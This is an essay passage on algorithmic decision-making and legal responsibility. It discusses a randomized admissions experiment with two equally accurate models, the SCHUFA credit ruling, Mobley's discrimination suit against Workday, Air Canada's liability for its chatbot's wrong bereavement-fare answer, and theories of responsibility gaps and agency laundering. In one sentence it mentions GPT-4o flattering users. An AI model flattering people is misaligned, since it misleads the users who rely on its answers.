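*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* reports an experiment that can distinguish them. The experiment covered 19,545 applications to a highly selective American university in 2022. Two models scored each applicant's chance of admission from 1 to 10. Both used the same method and the same kinds of information, but one was trained on the previous year's applicants and the other on applicants from the previous two years. They were about equally accurate overall but gave different scores to 73.2% of applicants,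 a clear case of model multiplicity. The researchers randomly chose which score the admissions officers saw, and the officers did not know which model had produced it.

The table shows the share of applicants whom the university admitted when the two scores differed.

| | Officers saw the higher score | Officers saw the lower score |
|---|---|---|
| First model gave the higher score | 4.5% | 4.2% |
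| Second model gave the higher score | 4.3% | 3.7% |

Overall, seeing the higher score raised the probability of admission by 0.42 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If officers had been following the scores, the effect should have grown with the gap between the two scores, but it varied with no clear pattern. The researchers conclude they can rule out an average effect of more than about one percentage point.

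Even a small effect could matter, though, because so few of these applicants got in. The best estimate is that the university admitted about 44 in 1,000 with the higher score and 40 in 1,000 with the lower one. An effect of one percentage point would have improved an applicant's chances by about a quarter. The experiment shows that the displayed score did not determine most outcomes, but a few people could still have missed out on a place because of an unlucky score.

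The university admitted a larger share of applicants at each higher score. The experiment suggests that the models had mostly predicted what the officers would do anyway, although the same pattern would appear if the officers were following the scores. As with probes in language models, a successful prediction does not show what determined the outcome.

The Wiesbaden court's finding is open to a similar doubt. Low scores would also coincide with refusals if banks investigated applicants' debts themselves and reached the same view as SCHUFA. That seems unlikely, since a bank that did this work would have little reason to buy the score. But a bank that wants to prove that its staff really decide could run the university's experiment, choosing at random between two equally accurate credit models.

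The admissions result may not hold in every organisation that puts a person in charge. The university offered the score as a rough guide to where officers should direct their attention, and it never used a cut-off. Its officers were experienced and also read essays and recommendation letters. We cannot tell from the experiment whether they ignored the score or took it seriously but discounted small differences. The experiment also compared one score with another rather than with no score, so having scores may still have changed which applications the officers read first.

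Other studies the paper cites found different effects. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges in Virginia gave longer sentences to people with higher risk scores, but were lenient with young defendants whose scores were high. Alex Albright found that judges in Kentucky more often replaced the recommended bail conditions with harsher ones for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants. Human discretion can therefore weaken a score's influence without making the outcome fairer.

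A score decides a case to the extent that changing the score alone would change the outcome. This can vary even within one bank. Suppose a bank automatically refuses applicants whose estimated risk is above 0.30, approves those below 0.10, and sends the rest to an officer who reads the file carefully. The score decides the loan for an applicant at 0.45, but for one at 0.20 it decides only that an officer will read the file. The bank chose this arrangement in both cases.

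### Workday and Air Canada

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through software made by Workday and never got one. He sued Workday, alleging that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Workday answered that it supplies software and that its customers do the hiring.

In July 2024 a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, let the case go ahead on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. In this area of law, an agent is someone to whom an employer has handed over part of its own work, such as rejecting candidates. Lin saw no reason to treat this work differently because software did it instead of a person. She contrasted what Mobley alleged with software that only applies an employer's criteria. By that reasoning, a vendor whose product only enforces an employer's cut-off faces less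 legal risk than one whose model ranks the candidates.

In May 2025 Lin allowed Mobley to pursue the age claim on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling found that the software had discriminated. The age claim relies on disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. Mobley therefore needs to show something close to dependence, one of the four senses in which an output can reflect a choice. He does not have to show that anyone at Workday, or the model itself, foresaw or wanted the rejections.

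Air Canada denied responsibility for a wrong answer from its chatbot. Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about fares in 2022, after a grandmother died. It replied that Moffatt could buy a ticket and claim the airline's bereavement discount within 90 days. The chatbot linked to a page with the actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

Christopher Rivers of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, decided the case in February 2024. Air Canada denied that it was liable for information the chatbot gave. Rivers took this as an argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. He ordered Air Canada to pay about 650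 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. The small-claims ruling does not bind other courts, but its reasoning is hard to fault, and Rivers did not need to work out whether the chatbot had decided anything.

### Gaps and laundering

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". In his view, people can fairly be held responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, including the ability to predict how it will behave. Nobody can fully predict a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory, so it would be unjust to blame its makers or operators for what it learns to do, and it would make no sense to blame the machine. Matthias thought society would have to give up such machines or accept the gap.

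Turing and Wiener would have agreed that people cannot foresee everything a machine will do. But people can control a risk without foreseeing each result, as OpenAI could have done by testing GPT-4o for flattery. Similarly, not knowing which child a badly trained dog will bite does not excuse someone who lets it off the lead in a playground.

A gap in responsibility may remain when everyone took reasonable care and nobody had reason to expect that kind of harm. This also happens with bridges and medicines, and companies are sometimes legally required to pay for such harm even when they are not at fault. Machine-learning models may make these cases more common, which would be a good reason to settle in advance who pays.

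Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham describe a different danger, which they call agency laundering, in which people hand a task to a technology and then let it shield them from having to account for bad results. Their examples include Facebook's automated suggestions to advertisers, which had offered anti-Semitic categories of users as audiences, and the algorithmic rating of schoolteachers. Nobody is responsible in Matthias's gap, whereas in agency laundering someone is responsible and obscures the fact. Moor's spokesman, who announces that a computer has decided on a layoff, would be an example if the managers had told the computer whom to pick.

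Companies can produce much the same result without trying to deceive anyone. SCHUFA could truthfully tell OQ that banks grant the loans, and a bank could truthfully tell her that her score was too low. She still wouldn't know why it was low. Hill and Rehak object to saying that software decides because they fear this kind of situation. But in the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice solved the problem by calling more things decisions.

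Andrew Selbst and colleagues propose a different remedy in *Deconstructing Design Decisions*. They argue that courts should examine the choices that went into a technology rather than treat it as a finished object. The research on classifiers supports them, because choices that look routine can change how a model classifies people. In a case like Mobley's, a court could ask what the model was trained to predict, whose past hiring decisions it was trained on, and whether anyone compared rejection rates by age before selling the model. The court would not have to settle whether the model has aims before it could find that somebody made a careless choice.

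This approach works better for patterns than for single outputs. A court could learn much about why a tool rejects older applicants more often and still be unable to say why it rejected one 52-year-old and not another. The approach also takes time and expert witnesses, which few people will pay for in a dispute over a ten-euro phone contract. Several companies may have made the relevant choices, as when a vendor trains a model and each employer picks its own settings.

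### Does a deciding model leave people less responsible?

Among people, responsibility is not a fixed quantity, and holding one person responsible need not make another less so. If a restaurant owner orders the chef to cut costs, and the chef decides to serve spoiled fish, both are to blame, and the chef's guilt does not halve the owner's. Employers answer for much of what their staff do at work, even though the staff make real decisions. Some people seem to resist saying that models decide because they assume that any responsibility given to a model must be taken from a person.

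The legal cases fit this pattern. Once the score counted as a decision, SCHUFA had new duties and the banks kept all of theirs. The more Workday's software does beyond applying an employer's criteria, the stronger the argument that Workday is liable, but the employers can still be liable too. Only Air Canada's defence would have reduced a company's responsibility. For it to succeed, the chatbot would have had to be held responsible for the mistake in the airline's place, which requires much more than being able to decide, and a chatbot has no money to pay damages. Similarly, even if the booking agent decided on the 11.40 train, the woman who gave it permission to pay still owes £62.

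When an adult freely commits a crime, we usually blame other people less for having made it possible. A shopkeeper who sells a kitchen knife is not to blame if the customer later stabs someone, partly because the shopkeeper had no reason to expect the crime and no control over the customer afterwards, and the customer can stand trial. If models were agents in the full sense that Cappelen and Dever have in mind, developers might claim the same excuse, but their claim would be weaker because they have far more control over a model than a shopkeeper has over a customer. And if Keshet is right that language models cannot answer for what they do, there is nobody else to take the blame.

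The developers' excuse would be more plausible if a future model could own property and keep its promises. Even then the excuse might fail, because employees can do both and their employers are still liable for what they do at work.

Saying that a model decides may still affect how people behave. Anupama Jolly and colleagues, whose work the admissions paper cites, found that working with algorithms that restrict people's autonomy makes it easier for them to act unethically and displace responsibility. A loan officer who keeps hearing that the system decides may stop reading the files, and then the score really will decide who gets a loan. The bank could guard against this by putting the officer's name on each refusal, along with a statement that the officer can overrule the score.
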